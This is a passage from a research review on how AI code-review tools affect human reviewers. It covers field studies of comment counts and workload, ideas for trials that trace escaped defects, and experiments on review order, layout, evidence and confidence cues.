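The share of accepted advice that is wrong matters most for the finished program, and it depends on the AI as well as the reviewer. At the acceptance rates from the assertion experiment, 41% of the accepted advice is wrong if half of the AI's suggestions are wrong, but 7% if one in ten is. A better model therefore reduces the number of wrong changes even if reviewers become no better at spotting them. The gain would be smaller if reviewers checked less carefully as mistakes became rarer, which may happen once a tool has been right for weeks.

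Measuring c and k in a live project would take some work but no new technology. Researchers could draw a random sample of AI suggestions, both accepted and rejected, and ask experts who know the project to judge each one without telling them what the developers decided. The reasons collected on GitHub can't replace this, because they come from suggestions that people hadn't adopted or comments they hadn't resolved, and a developer who believes a wrong comment doesn't reply to explain why it is wrong.

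## What happens to human review in live projects

Reviewers who reject every wrong AI comment may still search less for problems themselves. In a live project, the easiest sign to count is the number of comments people write before and after the project adds an AI reviewer. But a reviewer may write fewer comments because she has stopped looking, or because the AI's comments already cover what she would have written.

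### Three projects at one company

*Automated Code Review In Practice* studied the software division of Beko, a home appliance maker, which started using an AI reviewer called CodeReviewBot in November 2023. The bot ran on GPT-4 and posted an average of 3.65 comments per pull request. The researchers compared 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of them from after the bot was introduced.

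| | Human comments per pull request, before | After | Average time to close, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Project 2 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 0.31 | 0.28 | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min |

The rise in human comments in Project 1, the fall in Project 2 and all the changes in closing time were statistically significant, but the overall fall in human comments was not. The researchers suggest that pull requests took longer to close because their authors had to deal with the bot's comments as well as people's. They also warn that much of their data came from the summer, when holidays slow work down.

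The overall averages are a poor guide to either question, because the mix of projects seems to have changed. The figures for the three projects add up to the overall averages only if Project 2 supplied about two thirds of the pull requests before the bot arrived and about a fifth afterwards. With the earlier mix throughout, human comments would have fallen from 0.31 to about 0.16 per pull request, and closing time from 5 h 52 min to about 5 hours. With the later mix throughout, comments would have risen from about 0.24 to 0.28, and closing time from about 6 hours to 8 h 20 min. (This assumes that the project figures and the overall averages cover the same pull requests.)

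In Project 2, people wrote 78% fewer comments and closed pull requests in half the time. Either of two changes could explain this: reviewers relying on the bot to find problems, or authors fixing their code before anyone else read it. There is some evidence for the second. Across the three projects, authors made 88 commits (saved sets of changes) after the bot had commented and before a person had, compared with 69 after a person's comments. In Project 1, where human comments doubled, the bot may have primed reviewers to notice more, or they may have been discussing what it wrote. The study had no comparison projects without the bot and did not count the defects that got through.

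Atlassian, which sells an AI reviewer called Rovo Dev, reports a 35.6% drop in human-written review comments across more than 1,900 repositories, and 30.8% faster development cycles. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), who all list Atlassian as an affiliation, describe the tool in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*. The company presents the drop as a benefit, but people would also write fewer comments if they were reviewing carelessly.

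### Copilot's arrival in open-source projects

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the bot, which Beko's numbers can't show. GitHub made Copilot's reviewer available in February 2025. Among the maintainers studied, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, Copilot began reviewing pull requests for 689 and never did for another 1,902. The data covered 3,937 active projects, written mainly in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's activity with the change among maintainers who had not adopted Copilot by the same month.

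Adopters handled about 10% more pull requests than this comparison would predict. Submissions from human accounts rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. Most of these bots were simple programs rather than language models. They follow fixed rules, for example to update a component the project relies on. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then returned to their earlier level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while bot submissions kept rising. People's pull requests also added 14% fewer lines.

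Pull requests adopters handled had about 14% more review comments each. This doesn't show that people commented more, because the measure's definition doesn't exclude Copilot's comments.

At any given moment, an open pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to be merged if it came from a person, and about 21% less likely if it came from a bot, than pull requests Copilot hadn't reviewed. Both figures use the same comparison group, rather than separate ones for people and bots, so bot pull requests may merge slowly with or without Copilot. People or project settings determined which pull requests Copilot reviewed, and those may have differed from the rest in other ways. Copilot's apparent advantage shrank as changes got larger.

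The findings on workload are stronger than those on merging, and they give reason to doubt that an AI reviewer will shorten the queue. Quick, dependable feedback may encourage people to submit more. However, maintainers chose when to adopt Copilot, and some may have turned it on because they already expected a rush of submissions, which would also produce a jump in the first month.

The study can't show whether maintainers missed more defects, since it followed pull requests only until they merged. Suppose Ana's checkout change merges a day sooner than usual. Copilot may have helped her fix the crash on line 12 before Ben looked at it. Or Ben may have seen Copilot's review and skipped the second file, so the doubled discount reached customers. The merge time would be the same either way.

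### More code for the same reviewers

AI now writes much of the code in live projects, another change since AI reviewers arrived. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

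Over the study period, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

People do not seem to have given up searching once the AI had been through the code, even though the share of pull requests they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end, so the number with human comments rose from 39 to 65. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average per reviewer stayed nearly the same. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments per month throughout, while the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time would produce this pattern even if they never read an AI comment.

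Company policy also contributed to the fall. Late in the period, the company began letting some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval. The pull requests that people commented on moved no faster than before. The slowest tenth of these took more than about 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the volume rose.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured how many comments people attached to lines of code, per thousand changed lines, in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% on the others. They take the decline as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

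Over the same period, though, the median regular contributor's output grew by 183%, to 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers had written exactly as many comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to 1 / 2.83, or about 35%, of its earlier level. The match with the observed fall is rough because it compares a median contributor with totals for all projects. Still, the fall could have happened without anyone writing fewer comments, even though each line received less discussion. The study also didn't separate projects that used AI reviewers from those that didn't, so its results don't show what the AI's comments contributed.

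Comment counts can also overstate how much people review code, because some human comments give instructions to an AI tool instead of evaluating the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* sorted human comments by purpose in projects that had pull requests from both people and AI agents. Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, made up 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 2% on people's pull requests.

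### What people comment on

If an AI reviewer catches the small mistakes, people can spend their time judging whether a change is well designed and whether the project needs it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of the 322 people who answered the question agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward these higher-level concerns, and 14% disagreed. Some of the 24 developers the researchers interviewed credited AI review with clearing away low-level problems first.

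Other reasons for the shift are less encouraging. More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less in advance, so a reviewer may first see a design in the finished code. 56% said they spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem. Some interviewees reviewed at a high level because they had no time to review in more detail.

Leaving the details to the AI works only if it gets them right, but 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate that often. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. Developers suggested remedies for most problems with AI review, including inaccurate and long-winded comments, but Newman and colleagues found none for overreliance.

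AI review didn't seem to make the queue easier to manage either. The researchers tested four measures of how much people used AI for review or encountered its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Reviewers can work faster and still find it no easier to keep up if the number of pull requests grows as much as their speed does. The quality ratings also can't reflect defects that reviewers never noticed.

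Human review comments can also change for reasons unrelated to language models. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied six large open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run a project's tests automatically on each pull request. They compared how often reviewers commented on production code, which is the program itself, and on test code, which checks that the program works.

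Across all six projects, the balance of reviewers' comments between production and test files didn't change significantly. When the researchers left out the code editor VS Code, whose reviewers had made only 236 of their 24,796 comments on test files, the balance shifted toward production files. The odds that a production file received a comment, relative to those for a test file, rose by about 39% immediately after adoption, with no further trend. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, because the researchers excluded VS Code after seeing how unusual it was. But in two projects, pandas and Spark, reviewers also began commenting on a smaller share of the changed test files.

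Reviewers may have trusted the tests more once they could see them pass, which would be a mistake if a test were wrong. For example, if Ana wrote a test that expects the doubly discounted price, the check would pass and Ben would have one more reason to skip the second file. All six projects adopted the service between 2019 and 2023, before Copilot offered reviews. Sun and colleagues therefore warn researchers not to attribute changes in reviewing to AI when older automation may have caused them.

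### Four explanations for fewer comments

Anchoring is only one possible reason for a fall in human comments. Reviewers may also be dividing the work sensibly with the AI, they may have too much to review, or the code may have fewer problems left when they open it.

Heavier workload is the best-supported explanation. It explains why the number of commented reviews per person stayed flat at the company He and colleagues studied, and it matches what developers told Newman and colleagues. Among those who could compare, 47% said they now more often fall short of the thorough review they wanted to do, while 19% said this happens less often. Overloaded reviewers also have the strongest reason to rely on an AI, so workload and anchoring could make each other worse.

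The evidence for cleaner code is mixed. Developers at Beko did make many changes before a person commented. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites earlier studies which found that code quality didn't explain why some agent-written pull requests merged without comments. According to He and colleagues, pull requests labelled as AI-written also received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, so reviewers evidently didn't find the AI-written code easier to approve.

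A division of labour between AI and human reviewers would explain why people say they now focus more on design, and it would lower the number of human comments without making reviews worse. Some of the fall may also come from manners or priorities, as 38% of respondents to a question about coping strategies said they had become more selective about the comments they leave. These reviewers may be reading the code as closely as before, even if they no longer mention problems such as a clumsy variable name.

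Anchoring remains possible, but these studies of live projects hardly test it. They didn't record whether people's comments fell on lines that the AI had flagged or on lines that it had passed over. The four explanations lead to different expectations about the defects in unflagged code:

| Explanation | Defects left when a person starts reading | Share of the defects in unflagged code that people catch |
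|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | No change | Falls, even for reviewers with short queues |
| Division of labour | No change | Stays the same or rises |
| Heavier workload | No change | Falls as queues grow, with or without AI comments |
| Cleaner code | Fewer | Stays the same |

### Following the defects that escape

Comment counts can't fill in the right-hand column of that table. Data on defects found after the merge come closer to filling it, provided someone traces each defect to the lines responsible and checks whether the AI had flagged those lines.

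The existing figures on escaped defects are reassuring but coarse. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly while human review decreased. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But teams often fix a defect without undoing the whole pull request, as Ana would probably do with the doubled discount. These measures also cover only a short period and don't show where in the code the defect was.

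Even an accurate count of escaped defects needs to be compared with what people would have caught without the AI's comments. Suppose 100 defects reach review and people working alone catch 50. With an AI reviewer, authors fix the 60 defects it flags, which leaves 40 in unflagged code. People working alone would have caught 16 of those 40. If they still do, 24 escape. If the AI's comments narrow their search and they catch only 8, 32 escape. Both totals are lower than the original 50, and all the escaped defects are in unflagged code, so neither the total nor the location shows whether the search narrowed.

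A company could measure how AI comments affect human review by running the AI reviewer on every pull request, letting authors fix what it finds, and then hiding its comments from the human reviewer on a random half. On average, both halves would have equally clean code and equally long review queues. If reviewers who saw the comments missed more defects in code the AI hadn't flagged, the comments would be the cause. If they missed the same number but wrote fewer comments, they would be dividing the work with the AI without losing anything.

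Such a trial would have to be large, because serious defects rarely get through review. Suppose reviewers let through a traceable defect in unflagged code in 2% of pull requests when the comments are hidden, and in 2.5% when they are visible. The same power calculation as before gives about 13,800 pull requests per group, and more after adjusting for the same people reviewing many of them. That is roughly four months' work at the average rate of the company that He and colleagues studied, plus time for the defects to surface. Meta's trial of AI-written patches suggests that large companies can run a trial of this size.

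Tracing the defects would be harder than hiding the comments. A bug fix usually shows which lines were wrong, and the project's history shows which pull request introduced them. But when the defect is a missing check, there may be no faulty line to trace, so researchers would have to decide beforehand whether an AI comment elsewhere in the same function counts as flagging the defect.

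## Whether order, layout and confidence cues change the effect

A team that shows AI comments to its human reviewers can choose when the comments appear, how much of the page they fill, and whether they come with reasons or a confidence score. If any of these choices keeps human reviewers searching the rest of the code, the team could get the AI's findings without missing problems the reviewers would have found themselves.

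### Reading the code before the comments

If Ben reads Ana's change before he sees Copilot's comments, they can't steer his first search. Afterwards he can read them and add whatever he missed. Tufano and colleagues recommended this order, and the notation from earlier sections shows what it could gain. On his own, Ben finds a share a of the issues the AI reports and a share u₀ of the others. If he then accepts a share k of the correct comments about issues he hadn't found, then

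share of issues found, human first = r × (a + (1 − a) × k) + (1 − r) × u₀

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, people without AI comments caught 500 of the 1,000 bugs, and the best AI reviewer found 321 of the 500 they missed. If those people had then read the AI's comments and accepted 90% of the correct ones on those 321 bugs, they would have reached 789. Reviewers who read the comments first and narrowed their search, as in the earlier example, would have reached 703. Of the 86 extra bugs, 46 would be found because the reviewers' search wasn't narrowed. The other 40 are bugs that reviewers who read the comments first would lose by rejecting a correct comment, but that reviewers who searched first would already have found themselves.

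The gain from human-first review depends on people searching as hard as they would without an AI, and they may not if they know its comments are coming. It also depends on their accepting good comments after they have formed a view, and there is some reason to doubt that they will. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments on AI advice in which deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but experts who decided first also made less use of advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. If human-first reviewers accepted only 63% of the correct comments about bugs they had missed, their advantage in the benchmark example would disappear.

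*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the order with experts reading clinical images. The experts relied less on wrong AI advice when they made their own assessment before seeing it. Searches in December 2026 found no such test on code.

Telling reviewers to look at the code before the AI's comments may not be enough. The mammogram readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine each image before looking at the software's marks, and they still missed many cancers that the software hadn't marked. Ben would be less likely to drop a doubt about the doubled discount if he had to submit his own comments before seeing the AI's.

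The main drawback of having humans review first is that it takes longer. According to *From Evidence to Decision*, people decide faster when they see the AI's advice first. A human-first reviewer does a full review and then checks the AI's comments. In the benchmark example, she finds about 12% more bugs per change than an AI-first reviewer. If each review takes more than 12% longer, and nobody reviews the changes she doesn't get to, she finds fewer bugs in a week than an AI-first reviewer. That matters at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer's load had doubled.

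### What ten developers preferred

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, compared two ways of offering AI help at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten developers each reviewed two of the company's pull requests, which were similar in size and complexity. An assistant running OpenAI's o4-mini provided a summary of the change and possible points of concern before one review, and responded only when asked during the other. The researchers varied which pull request came with which kind of help. They included the on-request version partly because of Tufano and colleagues' experiment, hoping that reviewers using it would examine all the code.

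The developers generally preferred the summary, especially for large pull requests and unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask for help when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review. One would let the AI do most of the work on a small, low-risk change. These preferences make sense, but they mean the developers most wanted the AI to go first when they were least able to tell whether it was wrong.

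Several developers thought the assistant made reviews more thorough, and one guessed that a team missing ten issues today might miss two with such a tool. Another worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else while concentrating on them. That worry describes the narrowing problem, but it is a prediction. The study measured what the developers thought of the tool and didn't count the defects anyone found.

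The developer with that worry also proposed a different order, in which the AI first explains what the code does, then the reviewer looks for problems, and finally the AI says whether there are more. This would give Ben the context he needs without sending him to line 12. Tufano and colleagues similarly suggested adding summaries. AI comments hadn't made their participants more confident, and they suspected this was because the comments pointed to places in the code without helping anyone understand it. But a summary can also mislead, as the pull request description misled the AI reviewers in the Selenium example.

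The ten developers were volunteers, and researchers sat with them and sometimes helped them rephrase a question. The assistant ran in a separate chat window, but Aðalsteinsson and colleagues report that participants wanted it inside their usual tools, and one asked for expandable comments in the code. Some participants had trouble picking out the important findings in a long summary.

### Patches that reviewers don't need to see

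Meta tested a layout of this kind on a much larger scale. When a human reviewer comments on a change, Meta's tool writes a patch to implement the comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* reports two randomised trials from late 2024, with patches written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, reviewers saw a preview of each patch below the comment. In the second, the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, but continued to show them to the code's author. Both trials had a control group with no AI patches.

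| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time waiting for review or in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
| Time from publication to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.26% (p = 0.67) |

Collapsing the patches removed the measurable slowdown. Code authors still applied patches about as often, for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second.

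The second trial does not rule out a slowdown as large as the one in the first trial. Its increase of 1.24%, with a p-value of 0.66, implies a 95% range from about −4% to +7%. The trials also ran one after the other, and neither assigned reviewers at random to visible or collapsed patches. It is still plausible that collapsing the patches helped, since reviewers had felt responsible for checking them.

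The trials didn't count defects, so we don't know whether the extra time was wasted. Some of those reviewers may have stopped a bad patch. If the page had collapsed Copilot's suggestion for line 30, Ben would have saved a minute, but Ana would have been the only person who could stop the wrong date check from reaching the shop's customers.

These patches addressed comments that a person had already written, so we can learn little from them about whether AI comments draw reviewers away from unflagged code. But the same layout could ensure that the human reviews first, by keeping the AI's comments collapsed until Ben has submitted his own.

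### A warning, an extra reviewer and a prompt

A tool can also direct more of reviewers' attention to a change without saying what is wrong. At Meta, a language model scores each change for its risk of causing an incident once it is live. For the riskiest 5%, the review page shows a warning and highlights the code that looks risky. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week randomised trial of a workflow built around that warning.

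The trial covered 15,794 high-risk changes. For 7,813 of them, the system added a reviewer automatically. If the author tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, the system prompted them for a reason, and they could merge after giving one. The other 7,981 changes followed Meta's standard review workflow.

The paper doesn't specify whether the standard workflow included the warning. Its description of the review page suggests that both groups saw the warning, in which case the trial tested only the added reviewer and the prompt. If the control group didn't see the warning, the trial tested all three together. Either way, the trial doesn't isolate the warning's effect.

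Changes in the new workflow received 6.2% more comments, and 9% more comments of at least 200 characters. Authors abandoned 13% more of the changes, and 9.6% more ended up with a risk score below the warning threshold. The time from publication to merging increased by only 0.45%.

Much of what Paraspatki and colleagues describe as deeper review seems to come from more people commenting. The number of people commenting rose by 5.6%, almost as much as the number of comments, so each person wrote about as many comments as before. The time reviewers spent viewing a change rose by only 1%. The lower risk scores are also weaker evidence than a fall in incidents would be, because the score is a model's prediction and authors could clear the warning by lowering the score.

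A follow-up trial on 5,372 changes altered only how the system picked the extra reviewer, favouring people recently and actively involved with the code and its author. Those reviewers commented 9.9% more, and total viewing time rose by 10.8%. Choosing the right reviewer may therefore help more with reviewing a risky change than a warning does. Yu and colleagues' small experiment, in which risk scores seemed to help people find more defects, is still the better evidence for the effect of a warning alone.

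### Which comments lead to changes

The form of a comment also affects what people do with it. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,326 comments by AI review tools on GitHub. They followed 4,486 of these, along with 1,166 human comments from the same projects, to see whether the code later changed as requested. They used language models to judge this, and the models' judgements matched those of humans about 91% of the time on a sample of 150.

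People's comments led to changes 60% of the time. For the two AI tools that attached comments to a specific block of changed lines, the rates were 19.2% and 6.5%. For the two that commented on whole files, they were 4.2% and 0.9%. Attaching comments to specific lines seems to help, but the tools differed in other ways. The tool with the highest rate gave its model more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, so the content of its comments was probably better too.

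The other patterns come from AI comments that were specific enough to act on:

- When more than about half of a comment was code, it led to a change 23.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for comments without any code.
- For the most widely used tool, comments that a developer had requested led to changes 12.8% of the time, and automatic ones 6.8%. Across all the tools, the difference could be due to chance.
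- Authors with the least experience of a project acted on about 16% of comments, and those with the most on 3.3%.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that concise comments do better, but their evidence is thin. The correlation they report for length is −0.24, weaker than the 0.3 they treat as meaningful, and length isn't among the ten strongest factors when they analyse AI comments alone.

The tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. Nobody assigned the form of a comment at random, so a comment full of code may succeed because it is easy to paste in, or because an AI that can write out the fix has usually understood the problem. The study also didn't check whether the changes were improvements. Copilot's comment on line 30 is wrong but easy to accept, because it has everything this research recommends. It is short, points to one line and includes the replacement code.

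### Verdicts and evidence

A comment that is easy to apply should also be easy to check. The most detailed experiment on what helps people check an AI's claims used factual statements rather than code. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output.

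The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. The table shows how often people judged these sentences correctly.

| What people saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67% | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 86% | about 45% |

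(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

The full output helped most when the AI was right but did a lot of harm when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Search results and quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong, and they were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Another group saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. This also avoided over-reliance but didn't help, perhaps because people ignored both outputs.

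Confidence scores did little to prevent over-reliance on the AI. People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it when they also saw its confidence score, even though the score on these sentences never exceeded 62% and chance was 50%. People who saw only a verdict and a score also did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong (p = 0.042). The result for a verdict without a score fell just short of significance, so the experiment doesn't show that the score itself made things worse. A bonus that doubled the hourly pay of people who got at least 80% right did not reduce over-reliance on the full output either.

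In a later round, when people from the same pool had had more practice, the search results and quotations shown as evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with a confidence score lowered it. The same may happen in code review, where most reviewers have years of practice.

For a review comment, the evidence might be a failing test, a related function or a line from the requirements. On line 30, Copilot could quote the shop's promise that codes work through their last day. Ben could then decide for himself, whatever Copilot had concluded. AI reviewers seldom do this now. People sometimes point to existing code or documentation when they comment, but *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that AI agents give references for their proposed fixes less often.

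*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), the closest test on code review, measured trust under three explanation formats. People trusted the system most when full explanations tied its reasons to specific code changes (p = 0.0006). More trust is useful only if the comments are reliable, and explanations didn't make people's judgements more accurate in Kaufman, Murali and colleagues' assertion experiment.

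### Offering two answers

An AI could also show more than one possible answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a project that Jain also led, tested this on questions ranging from factual recall and reading long texts to spotting deception. The researchers showed people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation, but only on questions where the model was least confident.

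People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model's first choice was right (p = 0.006) and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance (p = 0.213).

Xu and colleagues take this gap as a sign of over-reliance. The problem is milder than in the fact-checking experiment, because when the model was wrong, people did no worse than they would have alone. But the second answer was less useful than it might have been, because participants tended to anchor on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

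On line 30, Copilot could usefully give two answers, saying that the code is right if discounts include their last day and wrong if they don't. Ben would then know to look up the shop's policy. But this experiment suggests he might still settle on whichever answer came first. However, the participants were members of the public answering difficult questions, and a programmer who knows the shop could do better.

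In the same study, the model split each problem into smaller questions and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with some kinds of problem but not with spotting deception, because the model's questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and not whether the speaker was being deceptive. An AI that gives reviewers a list of things to check could fail in the same way, by leaving out a necessary check.

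### What a confidence score can tell a reviewer

Confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the comments marked 80%, for example, are correct. Suppose an AI posts 100 comments and marks half of them 90% and half 60%. If the scores are calibrated, 5 of the comments marked 90% and 20 of those marked 60% are wrong. A reviewer with time to check only half the comments should check those marked 60%, where she could catch 20 of the 25 mistakes. But if the scores are miscalibrated and both groups are right 75% of the time, she will catch only about half the mistakes and place too much trust in the comments marked 90%.

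Calibrated confidence scores help reviewers choose what to check only if they also separate good comments from bad ones. An AI that is right 75% of the time could mark every comment 75% and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help anyone choose. In Xu and colleagues' tests on spotting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

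Searches in December 2026 found no experiment that put confidence scores on code review comments and measured how reviewers responded. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* tested a different kind of label, which showed whether a person or an AI had written a suggestion, and found no detectable effect on whether people accepted it.

A system can also use the AI's confidence without showing it to people. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority verdict on the rest. This got 89.3% of all the sentences right, or 91.3% when the people also saw the search results and evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The fact-checker's confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, and people did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. The method helps less when either of these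 conditions isn't met. A similar method added only 0.4 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' study, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in a study of that size.

A review tool could use its scores in this way to hold back doubtful comments or send them to someone who knows the code. But a comment's score doesn't cover code without comments. Copilot could correctly flag line 12 with a score of 99%, and Ben would still know no more about the doubled discount in the second file. Better scores could help people accept fewer wrong comments. To help them overlook fewer defects, a tool would have to show how well it had checked the code it didn't comment on, or what it couldn't check, such as how the shop handles payments.

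The table lists what researchers have tested so far, and how much of it applies to code review.

| Cue | Task tested | Effect found | Shown for code review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's advice | Clinical imaging | Less reliance on wrong advice | No |
| AI summary upfront instead of help on request | Pull requests at WirelessCar | Developers generally preferred the summary | Preference only |
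| AI patches visible to reviewers | Patches for human comments at Meta | 6.7% more viewing time, with no significant increase when collapsed | Yes for time, not for defects |
| Risk warning with an added reviewer and a merge prompt | High-risk changes at Meta | More comments and lower risk scores | Yes for the whole workflow, not for the warning alone |
| Comments tied to a block of code or made up mostly of code | AI comments on GitHub | Code changes more often | As an association only |
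| Full explanations tied to code changes | AI-assisted code review | More trust | Yes for trust, not for accuracy |
| Verdict with reasoning and evidence | Fact-checking | More accurate when the AI is right, less when it is wrong | No |
| Search results and evidence without a verdict | Fact-checking | More accurate when the AI is right, no worse when it is wrong, but no benefit after practice | No |
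| The model's two likeliest answers | Mixed difficult questions | 17.4 points more accurate when the model is right, no significant change when it is wrong | No |
| Confidence score | Fact-checking | Did not prevent over-reliance | No |
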